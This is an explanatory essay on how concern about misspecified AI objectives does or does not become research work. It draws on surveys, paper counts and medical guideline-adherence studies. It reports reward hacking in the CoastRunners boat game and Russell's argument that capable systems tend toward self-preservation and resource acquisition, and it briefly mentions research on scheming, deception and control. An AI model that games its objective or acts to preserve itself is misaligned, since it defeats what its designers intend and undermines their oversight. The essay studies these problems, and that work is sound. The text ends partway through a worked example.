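# How AI safety concerns become working priorities in research communities

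## What it means for a safety concern to shape research

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most AI researchers in a large 2023 survey called the problem of misspecified objectives important, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A misspecified objective is a goal that designers give an AI system but that differs from what they want, so pursuing it well gives bad results. The problem is central to alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment is part of AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, while capabilities research aims mainly to make them able to do more.

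The two survey answers are consistent, because a person can think a problem is important but also that it can wait, or that somebody else is better placed to solve it. Still, a concern that many people endorse and few act on does little to make AI systems safer. It becomes a working priority only when a community visibly uses it to decide how to spend time and money, whom to hire or what rules to set.

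### The concern about objectives

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers trained the program to raise its score, assuming that a high score would go with good racing. The program ended up circling in a lagoon off the main course, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

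The program scored highly on the measured objective without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. It had not malfunctioned, and a more capable learner with the same objective might well have found a circle that scored even higher.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this worry in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the assumption that machines can produce only what people have put into them. As evidence, he cited the learning programs of the day, including a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had written it.

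His examples of bad objectives were hypothetical. The owner of a bottle factory programs it to maximize productivity and goes bankrupt, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine learns from a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and adopts a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. The second example has the same structure as the boat race.

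In his best-known sentence on the subject, Wiener told people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The opening of that sentence, which is easy to omit when quoting it, limits the advice to machines that people cannot effectively interrupt because the action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the information to step in. Wiener thought a wrong purpose was most dangerous where correction was slow. He concluded that understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance, which is a claim about how researchers should divide their effort.

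In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the version that Grace and colleagues summarised for their respondents. He was responding to a discussion on the website Edge of *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of AI taking over was a kind of religious thinking. Lanier thought a cheap killer drone was as deadly when steered by teenagers as by an algorithm, so the danger lay in the actuator, the part that touches the physical world. Russell replied that many contributors to the discussion were answering poor arguments, such as the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring better ones.

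Russell's argument starts from what AI researchers try to build, which is systems that make high-quality decisions. He judges quality by how well the expected outcome scores on a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. A human designer presumably supplies this function. Russell saw two difficulties. The function may not match human values, which are hard to define. And a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

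Russell then described the problem mathematically. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. As he put it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a warehouse robot can divide ten units of effort between speed *s* and care *c*, so that *s* + *c* = 10, and its score is *s*. The score is highest at *s* = 10, which forces *c* = 0. A weak optimiser might stop at *s* = 6, leaving enough care that nobody notices the score omits it, but a strong one will reach the maximum.

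The word "often" is an important qualifier. If being careful did not slow the robot down, maximising speed would give no reason to reduce care. The problem arises when the measured and unmeasured variables compete for something, and Russell's point about resources suggests that for very capable systems they usually would.

He later applied the argument to a widely used system, YouTube's recommendation algorithm, in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The algorithm's objective was viewing time, and it reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views because that kept them on the site. This case is weaker evidence than the boat race, where anyone can watch the boat go round in circles. The claim about YouTube depends on what users would have watched without the algorithm, and Lanier had pointed out that recommendation systems leave no unaffected population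 to compare with.

Russell ended his 2014 comment by calling on his own field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He wanted AI researchers to treat alignment as an intrinsic part of their work, much as fusion researchers treat containment. Researchers who find his argument convincing but change nothing about their work have accepted his premises without the conclusion he cared about.

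### Stated and operative belief

A stated belief is one that a person or community professes, for instance in a survey or an open letter. An operative belief is one that changes what they do when acting on it means giving something up.

A safety concern counts as shaping research only if researchers give something up for it, which excludes gestures that take little effort. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it. Signing takes a minute and leaves the signer free to work on anything, so it is evidence of little beyond stated belief. According to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, about 300 research groups had applied for research money by the end of March. An application is better evidence because it takes days of work, although the applicants also hope to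 gain funding.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, made a similar distinction in 1974. A person's espoused theory is the answer he usually gives when asked how he would behave in a given situation. His theory-in-use is what governs his actual behaviour, and it tends to be tacit; the essay *Chris Argyris* quotes their comparison with the grammar that people follow in speech. According to the summary in *Resource papers in action research*, people are often unaware that their two theories differ, so plain hypocrisy can't be the general explanation. More careful questioning may therefore only produce a more careful version of the espoused theory.

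The leader of a research group may say that the group takes the most important problems first, while its decisions over several years fit the rule of taking whichever problem is most likely to yield a paper by the next deadline. Schön noted in *The Reflective Practitioner* that when a stated rule and a working rule diverge, the same outcome can be an error under the first and a match under the second. If the group ends the year with four accepted papers and no safety work, it has failed by the leader's stated rule but succeeded by the working one, and probably nobody in the group will feel that anything went wrong.

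Philosophers disagree about whether someone like the group leader *believes* that important problems come first. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Kaipeng, an invented convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but still trembles on the battlefield. Another character, Ben, reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed, but drives straight towards it the next morning.

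Schwitzgebel treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to say certain things, feel and reason in certain ways, and act accordingly. Kaipeng has some of these dispositions but not others, so he is in between believing and not believing, much as a person who is honest about everything except her love life is neither simply honest nor simply dishonest. The careful approach is to describe which dispositions he has.

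Others want a firmer verdict. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people believe what they reflectively endorse, and attribute the trembling to something else, such as habit or what Gendler calls "alief". Schwitzgebel answers that reflection and habit are too entangled for belief to belong to only one of them. David Hunter instead credits the person with the belief that shows in his behaviour. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves out everything the person would defend in an argument. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, proposes that confidence itself changes with context, so that Kaipeng is sure of his Stoicism in the study and much less sure under fire. Schwitzgebel objects that this gives no way to describe Kaipeng's overall attitude, for example while he is asleep or thinking about something else.

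Even if Rowbottom's view fails as a general theory of belief, it suggests something to check. A researcher could be more confident that misspecified objectives matter when she fills in a questionnaire about AI risk than when she plans next year's work. If so, a survey measures her belief at the wrong moment, and asking the same question during project planning should give a different answer.

These examples fit research only partly, because Ben has a lapse and Kaipeng a reflex, whereas people choose research projects over weeks and have time to notice an inconsistency. Schwitzgebel (2017) gives a closer example in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* with Kennedy, who sincerely says that money matters little above a basic income but whose choices suggest otherwise. He argues that to believe something fully, a person must also "walk the walk". His reasons are openly practical, in that defining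 belief this way directs attention to how people live. Someone who rejects the definition can still distinguish stated belief (what people say) from operative belief (what they do), because the distinction doesn't require deciding which one is the real belief.

The claim that misspecified objectives are an important problem does not entail that a particular researcher should spend the next year on them. A researcher can be fully convinced of the claim and never draw that conclusion, or consider it and reject it for good reasons. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that earlier theories in psychology failed to account for when a particular belief influences behaviour, and it treats the inference from belief to behaviour as a subject in its own right.

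#### Why inaction does not prove disbelief

What people do depends on their constraints as well as their beliefs. A doctoral student whose stipend comes from a robotics grant may think about reward hacking every day but have to work on robots. Schwitzgebel allows for this with what he calls excusing conditions, and he uses the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. We would normally expect the skater to warn others. If he stays silent because the sun keeps him from seeing them, his silence is not evidence that he lacks the belief.

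But Schwitzgebel adds that excuses need a limit, since otherwise no behaviour could count against a claim about what someone believes. He leaves open what principle should set that limit. For research, a workable test is to look at the choices that remained available. Suppose the robotics student may pick either of two thesis topics, both acceptable to the supervisor and the funder, and one of them concerns objectives that robots exploit. Or suppose a professor receives money with no conditions attached. If researchers repeatedly pass over the safety topic in situations like these, the constraint explains less, and it becomes more plausible that the concern is not operative.

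Whether someone works on safety does not prove whether they believe in the danger. A person may join a safety team because it pays best or has the most interesting colleagues. A researcher who shares Lanier's opinion, says so, and works on something else is acting consistently with that opinion.

### Who decides, and at which level

A research community is a group of people who work on related problems, read and review one another's papers, and train newcomers. Communities can overlap, and one can be part of another. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) described AI safety as a young community inside the larger AI field. It had no conference of its own. Its members met in workshops and panels at the big AI conferences, a few laboratories held regular talks, and philanthropic organisations concerned with long-term risks had taken an interest. Research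 on fairness in machine learning had by then grown from a conference workshop into a separate conference. AI safety researchers already give priority to safety, so the interesting question is how safety concerns become priorities in the larger field.

Within that field, several kinds of people decide what gets done. Researchers propose projects. Supervisors accept students and attach them to grants, often before the student has a topic. Funders choose which calls to issue and which applications to fund. Reviewers decide which results reach the main conferences and journals. Employers assign staff and computing power to teams. Each can stop a project that the others would allow, but none decides how much research a concern receives in total. Even a supervisor, a funder and a reviewer who all consider misspecified objectives important may each be waiting for one of the others to act first.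 Wiener observed that scientific work takes so long that an individual scientist can contemplate only a very limited part of it.

A safety concern can shape research at three levels: one researcher's choice of project, a community's allocation of effort, and an institution's rules. Wiener is an example of the first. A 2017 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* quotes his autobiography on his decision to give up secrecy about his work for "a position of the greatest publicity", so that people would hear about the dangers of the new technology. He changed his own conduct, but six decades after his article in *Science*, Andrus and colleagues still called AI safety a nascent community.

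An invented department shows how the levels come apart. It has 100 researchers, five of whom work on safety.

- One researcher reads Russell, drops a project on image generation and starts to study reward hacking. In the same month a safety researcher leaves for a job elsewhere, and the department fills the post with a specialist in computer vision. One person's priorities have changed, and the department still has five people on safety.
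- A funder then pays for ten new doctoral places in safety, and ten students who had wanted to do such work for years fill them. The share rises from 5 in 100 to 15 in 110, or about 14 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, and the rules are the same as before.
- Next the department requires every project proposal to include a paragraph on how the project's objective could go wrong. All 110 researchers write the paragraph and carry on with the projects they had planned, so that the rule has changed and the work has not, a pattern that students of organisations call decoupling.

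The last result depends on how strictly the rule is enforced. If a committee reads the paragraphs and can reject a proposal, some projects may change even though the researchers think the exercise is pointless.

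## Measuring the gap between what researchers say and what they work on

To measure this gap, an investigator fixes the wording of the concern, counts the people who endorse it, finds out how they rank it against rival problems, counts what they work on, and then compares what they say with what they work on. Investigators often get this comparison wrong. For example, the difference between "70 per cent of researchers want more AI safety research" and "4 per cent of papers are about AI safety" is not the gap, because the first figure counts people, the second counts papers, and "AI safety" covers different work in each.

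### Fixing the wording

Much of the evidence on what AI researchers think about misspecified objectives comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed the field four times since 2016. Respondents read a condensed version of Russell's 2014 comment, up to the line about getting exactly what you ask for, and then say whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is. The passage and the three questions are the same in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so new wording can't explain a shift in the answers between those years.

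AI Impacts also asks respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. It defines this as research whose main aim is to reduce risk. Its examples include making models easier for humans to interpret, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), research on existential risk, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. In 2023 half the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no difference to the answers.

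A person who worries only about biased hiring software can reasonably reply that society should do "much more", so that answer is not evidence of support for work on misspecified objectives. Only the Russell questions provide that evidence.

### Counting endorsements

For each round, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had recently published at leading venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and five conferences and a journal from 2023. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, which left 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

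| Survey round | Respondents | Response rate | Want society to prioritise safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts puts most questions to a random part of its sample, so only 167 people answered the priority question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. With groups this small, chance alone can move the result by about eight percentage points in 2016 and six in 2022. The jump from 49 to 68 per cent is much too large to be explained by chance, but the changes since 2022 are too small to mean much.

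Support for Russell's argument also grew. In 2016, about two thirds of respondents thought the problem it describes was at least moderately important. In 2023, 86 per cent did, with 32 per cent choosing "moderately important", 41 per cent "very important" and 13 per cent "among the most important problems in the field".

The question's format probably increased agreement with Russell's argument. Respondents see a persuasive argument with no reply to it, and three of the five possible answers begin with "yes". In the same survey, 55 per cent of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. One person can hold both opinions, since Russell himself complained about bad arguments for worrying. Still, respondents mostly endorsed his argument while mostly attributing such concerns to misunderstanding, so the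 survey doesn't clearly show that researchers in the field share his concern.

#### The people who didn't answer

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and they may think differently from those who did. Among respondents, 70 per cent supported more safety research. Across everyone contacted, that majority would disappear only if support among non-respondents were below about 46 per cent, far lower than among respondents, because 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 46 comes to just under 50. A much smaller difference would remove the majority who called Russell's problem at least very important. They made up 54 per cent of respondents, and would no longer be a majority if the figure among non-respondents were 49 per cent.

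AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the method, gives reasons to think that the majority who did not respond are not so different from those who did. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, after a pilot study comparing paid and unpaid groups. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about risk annoyed them. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers, so even a large difference of opinion would barely change the overall results.

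The most telling check, though, was on a different question, the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. When Grace excluded everyone who had given more than a little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of that risk stayed the same. This doesn't show that opinions on Russell's problem would also stay the same. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures*, thought the survey was about as good as one could reasonably expect, but wanted to see the answers weighted to correct for who had replied.

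Weighting can't add the views of researchers who were never invited to the survey. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. These researchers' opinions matter out of proportion to their numbers because of what they build.

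### Ranking the concern against its rivals

Survey respondents can call every problem important without choosing between them. The question about the value of working on Russell's problem today requires them to compare it with other problems in AI. In 2023, 31 per cent said working on it was more valuable, 39 per cent said it was as valuable, and 30 per cent said it was less valuable.

Respondents endorsed work on the problem less strongly than the importance figures suggest, but they didn't dismiss it. The share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems rose from about a third in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023, which moved it from a below-average priority to an average one.

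Practically the same number of respondents answered the two questions (1,322 and 1,321), so the results can be compared to find the minimum share who separate importance from priority. Since 54 per cent rated the problem very important or higher, and only 31 per cent rated it more valuable to work on today than other problems, at least 23 per cent must have considered it very important without giving it priority. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 31 per cent may have thought the problem only moderately important.

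An average rating for a problem is also compatible with very little work on it. If researchers in a field divide their time equally among 50 problems, each problem gets 2 per cent. Someone who thinks work on misspecified objectives is exactly as valuable as work on the other problems should be satisfied with that share.

Respondents may not all have meant the same thing by "important". In *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a discussion of the results on the forum LessWrong, one contributor thought it "crazy" not to count the problem among the most important in the field. Someone replied that importance depends on having "a reasonable attack", not on the consequences. In the 2023 survey, 57 per cent thought the problem harder than others in AI. A respondent who defined importance as the reply did could therefore have rated the problem less important because it is hard, while still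 taking the danger seriously.

#### Lists and open questions

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven possible AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the human role in decisions came tenth. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the two scenarios about wrong goals drew 46 and 43 per cent, against 83 per cent for false information. A respondent might give a scenario a low rating because it seems mild or because it seems unlikely, and the answers don't show which.

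Even fewer researchers raise the concern when nobody prompts them. In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent and existential risk for 3 per cent. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent).

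The 4 per cent and 54 per cent figures are compatible because the open question measures what comes to mind first, while the Russell question measures whether an argument persuades someone who has just read it. A researcher can sincerely call misspecified objectives a very important problem and still name deepfakes as her main worry. The open question is probably the better guide to what researchers think about on an ordinary working day.

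The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts to put a probability on human extinction hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent. Both figures follow from the published counts. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6 per cent) started the survey and 4,260 (4.3 per cent) were included in the analysis. Dividing analysed respondents by invitations for AI Impacts too lowers its 2023 rate from 15 to 14 per cent and its 2024 rate from 10 to 8 per cent. AI Impacts still has the higher response rate, but by a smaller margin than the dispute suggests.

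The samples also differ. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had written preprints in four areas of computer science, including scientists from other fields who only apply AI tools. This may explain some of the difference in worries.

#### Asking for society's effort and offering one's own

None of these questions requires the respondent to give anything up. The priority question is about what "society" should do, so respondents can favor doing more without changing what they do.

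If four of a field's 100 researchers work on safety, and 70 of the 100, including those four, want the effort doubled, then four more people need to switch. The other 62 supporters can keep working on computer vision or robotics without inconsistency, and it would be a bad idea for all of them to switch. So a field in which 70 per cent want more safety research and 92 per cent work on something else may have no gap between what researchers say and what they work on. A gap appears if, years later, fewer than eight people work on safety because every supporter expected someone else to switch.

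The wording "relative to how much it is currently prioritized" also makes answers from different years hard to compare, because the current level changes. A researcher who thinks that safety deserves a tenth of the field's effort will answer "more" whether the actual share is 1 per cent or 8 per cent. The nearly constant level of support since 2022 could mean that researchers have kept a fixed target in mind while the field moved towards it, or that they would want more whatever the current level.

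### Counting the work

People can act on a concern through protest as well as research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in summer 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. Signing a petition against one's employer takes more courage than signing a general open letter. But protests are rare and hard to aggregate, whereas papers are dated and public, and take months of work.

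The most comprehensive count so far, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

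| Conference year | Safety papers out of all accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share grew about 25-fold, most sharply between 2023 and 2024. The missing NeurIPS papers for 2026 shouldn't change this trend, since the three conferences have had similar shares.

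It is harder to tell whether researchers gave up other work for safety, because the conferences grew so fast. Between 2023 and 2025 the yearly number of accepted papers rose by 5,630, and safety papers made up 643 of that increase, or 11 per cent. The number of papers on everything else also rose, from 6,518 to 11,505. A field can add safety papers in this way for years without any researcher dropping an earlier line of work, since the new papers may come from students who choose different topics from their elders.

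#### How the definition sets the share

Safety papers make up 4.2 per cent of the total over the whole period, but this share depends on which subfields count as safety. The largest is interpretability, with 657 papers. Some researchers study the inside of a model to make it safer, others because they are curious or want it to perform better. Without interpretability, the share falls to 3.0 per cent. It falls to 2.5 per cent without adversarial robustness as well (298 papers), which concerns inputs designed to fool a model and also matters for ordinary reliability.

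In the other direction, AI Impacts' definition of safety research could include work on bias, which the paper count puts under ethics and fairness. A count that matched the survey's definition would be higher than 4.2 per cent. The choice of definition can easily halve or double the share of research counted as safety, so two counts may disagree without either being wrong, and a share quoted without its definition is hard to interpret.

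#### Errors of the classifier

A language model that reads only abstracts will make mistakes, and where safety papers are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false entries than real ones. If the model had wrongly classed 1 per cent of other papers as safety papers, it would have produced about 27 false entries in 2019. It classed only nine papers as safety papers that year, so its rate of false entries was at most a third of 1 per cent. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026 would be wrong, too few to change the trend much.

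This argument assumes that the classifier's error rate stayed constant, and there is good reason to doubt that. If more researchers now use "alignment" and "safety" in abstracts that would once have gone without these words, the classifier will wrongly include more papers in recent years than it did in 2019. It may also have missed early papers that dealt with unsafe objectives before the current vocabulary caught on, which would make the growth look steeper than it was.

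#### Old work under a new label

Relabelling happens when researchers continue the same work but describe it in the terms of a new concern. A group that trains chatbots to follow instructions might have published ten papers on "instruction following" in 2021 and ten on "alignment" in 2026, with much the same methods and experiments. The count of safety papers would rise by ten even though the group's priorities hadn't changed. The researchers may have relabelled their work in good faith, because they learned the new word from reviewers or decided that it better described what they had been doing all along.

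Alignment training is probably the subfield most exposed to this error, because a model that does what its users intend is a better product as well as a safer one. Papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, on monitoring, and on scheming and deception by models are harder to explain as renamed older work, because there was little work on these topics until recent years. But they make up only 142 papers, or 6 per cent of the safety total.

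In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the compilers could retrieve had one, so most of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety community. This may reflect new work as the concern spreads through the larger field, but relabelling existing work as safety could also produce much the same pattern.

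Two checks could help show whether growth in safety papers reflects new work or new wording. One is to remove the safety vocabulary from a sample of abstracts from 2021 and 2026, then have readers classify the papers using only the methods and experiments described. If the share classified as safety work drops sharply for 2026 but not for 2021, much of the growth is in wording. The other is to compare each author's recent papers with their earlier ones. An author who moved from image generation to reward hacking has changed direction. But if the earlier papers use the same training method on the same kind of data, the author has probably changed only how they introduce the work.

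#### Work that never reaches a conference

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of safety research appears. It includes only nine papers on control (keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them), though safety researchers discuss both topics constantly.

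Frontier labs are the largest unknown. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, often because their staff worked with outside researchers. Their unpublished safety work may or may not be many times larger. These companies also leave much of their capabilities research unpublished, so the conference share isn't necessarily too low. If they withhold the same proportion of both, the share is roughly right even though both totals are far too small.

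The conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, so the count of accepted papers reflects what reviewers liked as well as what researchers chose to work on. A count of submissions would be closer to the researchers' own priorities.

### Comparing like with like

Among the 17 subfields, the closest match for misspecified objectives is alignment training (457 papers) together with scalable oversight (164), which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. Together they account for 621 papers, or 27 per cent of the safety papers and 1.1 per cent of all papers over 2019–2026. If they also made up 27 per cent of safety papers in 2026 alone, they would be about 2.2 per cent of all papers that year, but the mix of subfields has shifted over time, so that ratio may no longer hold.

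These numbers are a rough proxy at best. Many papers on alignment training take the objective for granted and look for a more efficient way to train a model on it, so they don't address Russell's problem. Each paper also gets only one subfield, so a paper that shows how a robot exploits its reward may be classed under red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or outside the safety class altogether. If half of the 621 papers had nothing to do with misspecification and 200 relevant papers were classed elsewhere, the total would be about 510 papers, or 0.9 per cent. This is near the original figure only because the two errors offset each other.

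With that caution, how closely researchers' work matches what they say depends on which survey answer one uses. The 86 per cent who grant Russell's problem some importance can't usefully be compared with the 1.1 per cent of papers, but the even split on its value today can be, at least loosely. In the imaginary field of 50 equal problems, "as valuable as the others" implied 2 per cent of the effort, and the actual share seems to be somewhere near that. But nobody knows how many problems AI has. If respondents were thinking of ten big ones, the same answer would imply 10 per cent, and the field falls far short of that.

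Like a choice of project, the open question about the greatest worry allows a person only one answer. Alignment and control made up 4.0 per cent of the worries in summer 2024, and safety made up 4.2 per cent of the papers that year. The agreement may well be a coincidence, because the safety class is much wider than alignment and control and the two samples are different, so it doesn't establish that people work on what worries them most.

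The order of events is more informative. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, yet safety made up only 1.0 per cent of accepted papers in 2022. By 2024 that share had more than quadrupled, while support had risen by just four points. If the change in opinion led to more safety work, it took years to do so. Relabelling could account for part of the growth in papers. Any growth it doesn't explain must have come from a change in something other than agreement between 2022 and 2024, either for researchers who were already in favour or for newcomers.

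A better measurement would use the same description of the work in the survey and in the count of papers. An investigator could ask researchers what share of the field's effort should go to cases in which a system pursues an objective other than the one its designers want, and then have readers count the papers that fit that description. If the median answer were 5 per cent and 2 per cent of the papers fit, the gap would be three percentage points, with no dispute about what "safety" means. The investigator could also ask each respondent how much of their own working time they expect to spend on such cases over the next two years, and look up their papers afterwards.

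## Finding out why agreement does not lead to work

A researcher who agrees that misspecified objectives are an important problem may still work on something else because she thinks another problem matters more, because she doesn't know where to start, or because she can't leave the project that pays her. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, another paper about the danger won't help someone who is already worried and needs a supervisor.

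To find out what is holding researchers back, it helps to divide the path to working on a concern into seven steps. A researcher who gets to the end

1. has heard of the concern,
2. understands it,
3. agrees with it,
4. ranks it above the alternatives open to her,
5. sees a way to contribute,
6. can afford to switch, and
7. does so.

An investigator can then look for the step at which most people stop.

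### Where physicians stop

Medicine has better data on this than AI does, because public bodies issue precise recommendations to thousands of physicians at once. Pathman, Konrad and colleagues proposed in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) that physicians become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and finally adhere to it regularly. They mailed questionnaires about two vaccine recommendations to 3,014 family physicians and paediatricians in nine US states, and about two thirds replied.

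| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Newer (acellular) whooping cough vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Adopted | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Adhered | 30.1% | 35.2% |

About a third of physicians adhered to each recommendation, but the others stopped at different stages. With hepatitis B, most of those who didn't adhere had already decided to give the vaccine, and only 39 per cent of adopters adhered. More evidence for the vaccine would have done little to change what the other adopters did. With whooping cough, about three quarters of adopters adhered, and most of the physicians who didn't adhere had either disagreed with the recommendation or agreed but not adopted it. Physicians reported their own adherence, so actual adherence may have been lower.

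More physicians adopted the hepatitis B recommendation than agreed with it, because 11 per cent of all physicians adopted it without agreeing. *Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998), a later paper by some of the same researchers, lists influences on physicians that may explain this, including school vaccination rules, demand from parents, the policies of a medical practice and the behaviour of other physicians. Similarly, an engineer may test a model for reward hacking because her employer requires it before release, whatever she thinks of the danger.

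Apart from that 11 per cent, the model fitted well, and about nine in ten physicians followed it at every step for each vaccine. Each characteristic of a physician or practice typically predicted progress through only one or two steps, so a remedy that gets people past one step may not help them past the next.

Whether people act on a recommendation also depends on its content. Freed and colleagues describe how physicians quickly adopted a change to the schedule for the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of serious infections in infants. The extra doses fell at two, four and six months, when children already came in for another vaccine. By analogy, a safety test that researchers can add to an existing experiment should spread more easily than one that needs its own project.

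The analogy is weakest at the fourth step, ranking, which the medical model leaves out. A physician who gives one vaccine can still give the others, but a researcher who spends a year on reward hacking can't spend that year on robotics. Many researchers probably stop at this step, some for good reasons.

#### The barriers that surveys miss

The reasons surveys find depend on the reasons they ask about. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 120 surveys and found seven kinds of barrier. Physicians may not know that a guideline exists, may not know what it recommends, or may disagree with it. They may doubt that they can follow it or that following it would help. They may also find it hard to change old routines, or lack time, money or staff.

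Of the 120 surveys, 70 tested only one kind of barrier and none tested more than five. If a researcher asks only whether people have heard of a guideline, the only barrier she can find is ignorance, so she will probably recommend an information campaign.

The size of each barrier varied widely from one guideline to another. Between 1 and 84 per cent of physicians were unaware of the guideline, and between 1 and 65 per cent doubted they could follow it. So the review can't show which barrier is usually the largest, and a remedy that worked for one guideline may fail for another. It does suggest that investigators should measure whether people have heard of a recommendation separately from whether they know what it says. Only three surveys measured both, and in each of them more physicians were unfamiliar with the guideline's content than unaware that it existed.

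Doubt about whether an action does any good is easy to overlook. According to Cabana and colleagues, advice from a physician may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3 per cent to 5 per cent. That is a large benefit across a country, but a physician who advises 100 smokers will see about 95 of them carry on smoking, and can't tell which of the other five quit because of her. Similarly, if a safety researcher's work prevents an accident, nobody can see that it did.

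### A worked example

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the share of researchers who pass each step. The last column shows how many safety workers the field would end up with if only that step's pass rate rose by ten percentage points.

| Step | Share who pass, of those who reached the step | Researchers left | Final number of workers if the share rose by ten points |
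|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the concern | 90% | 900 | 20 |
| Understands it | 80% | 720 | 20 |
| Agrees | 80% | 576 | 20 |
| Ranks it above alternatives | 25% | 144 | 25 |
| Sees a way to contribute | 50% | 72 | 22 |
| Can afford to switch | 50% | 36 | 22 |
| Does so | 50% | 18 | – |

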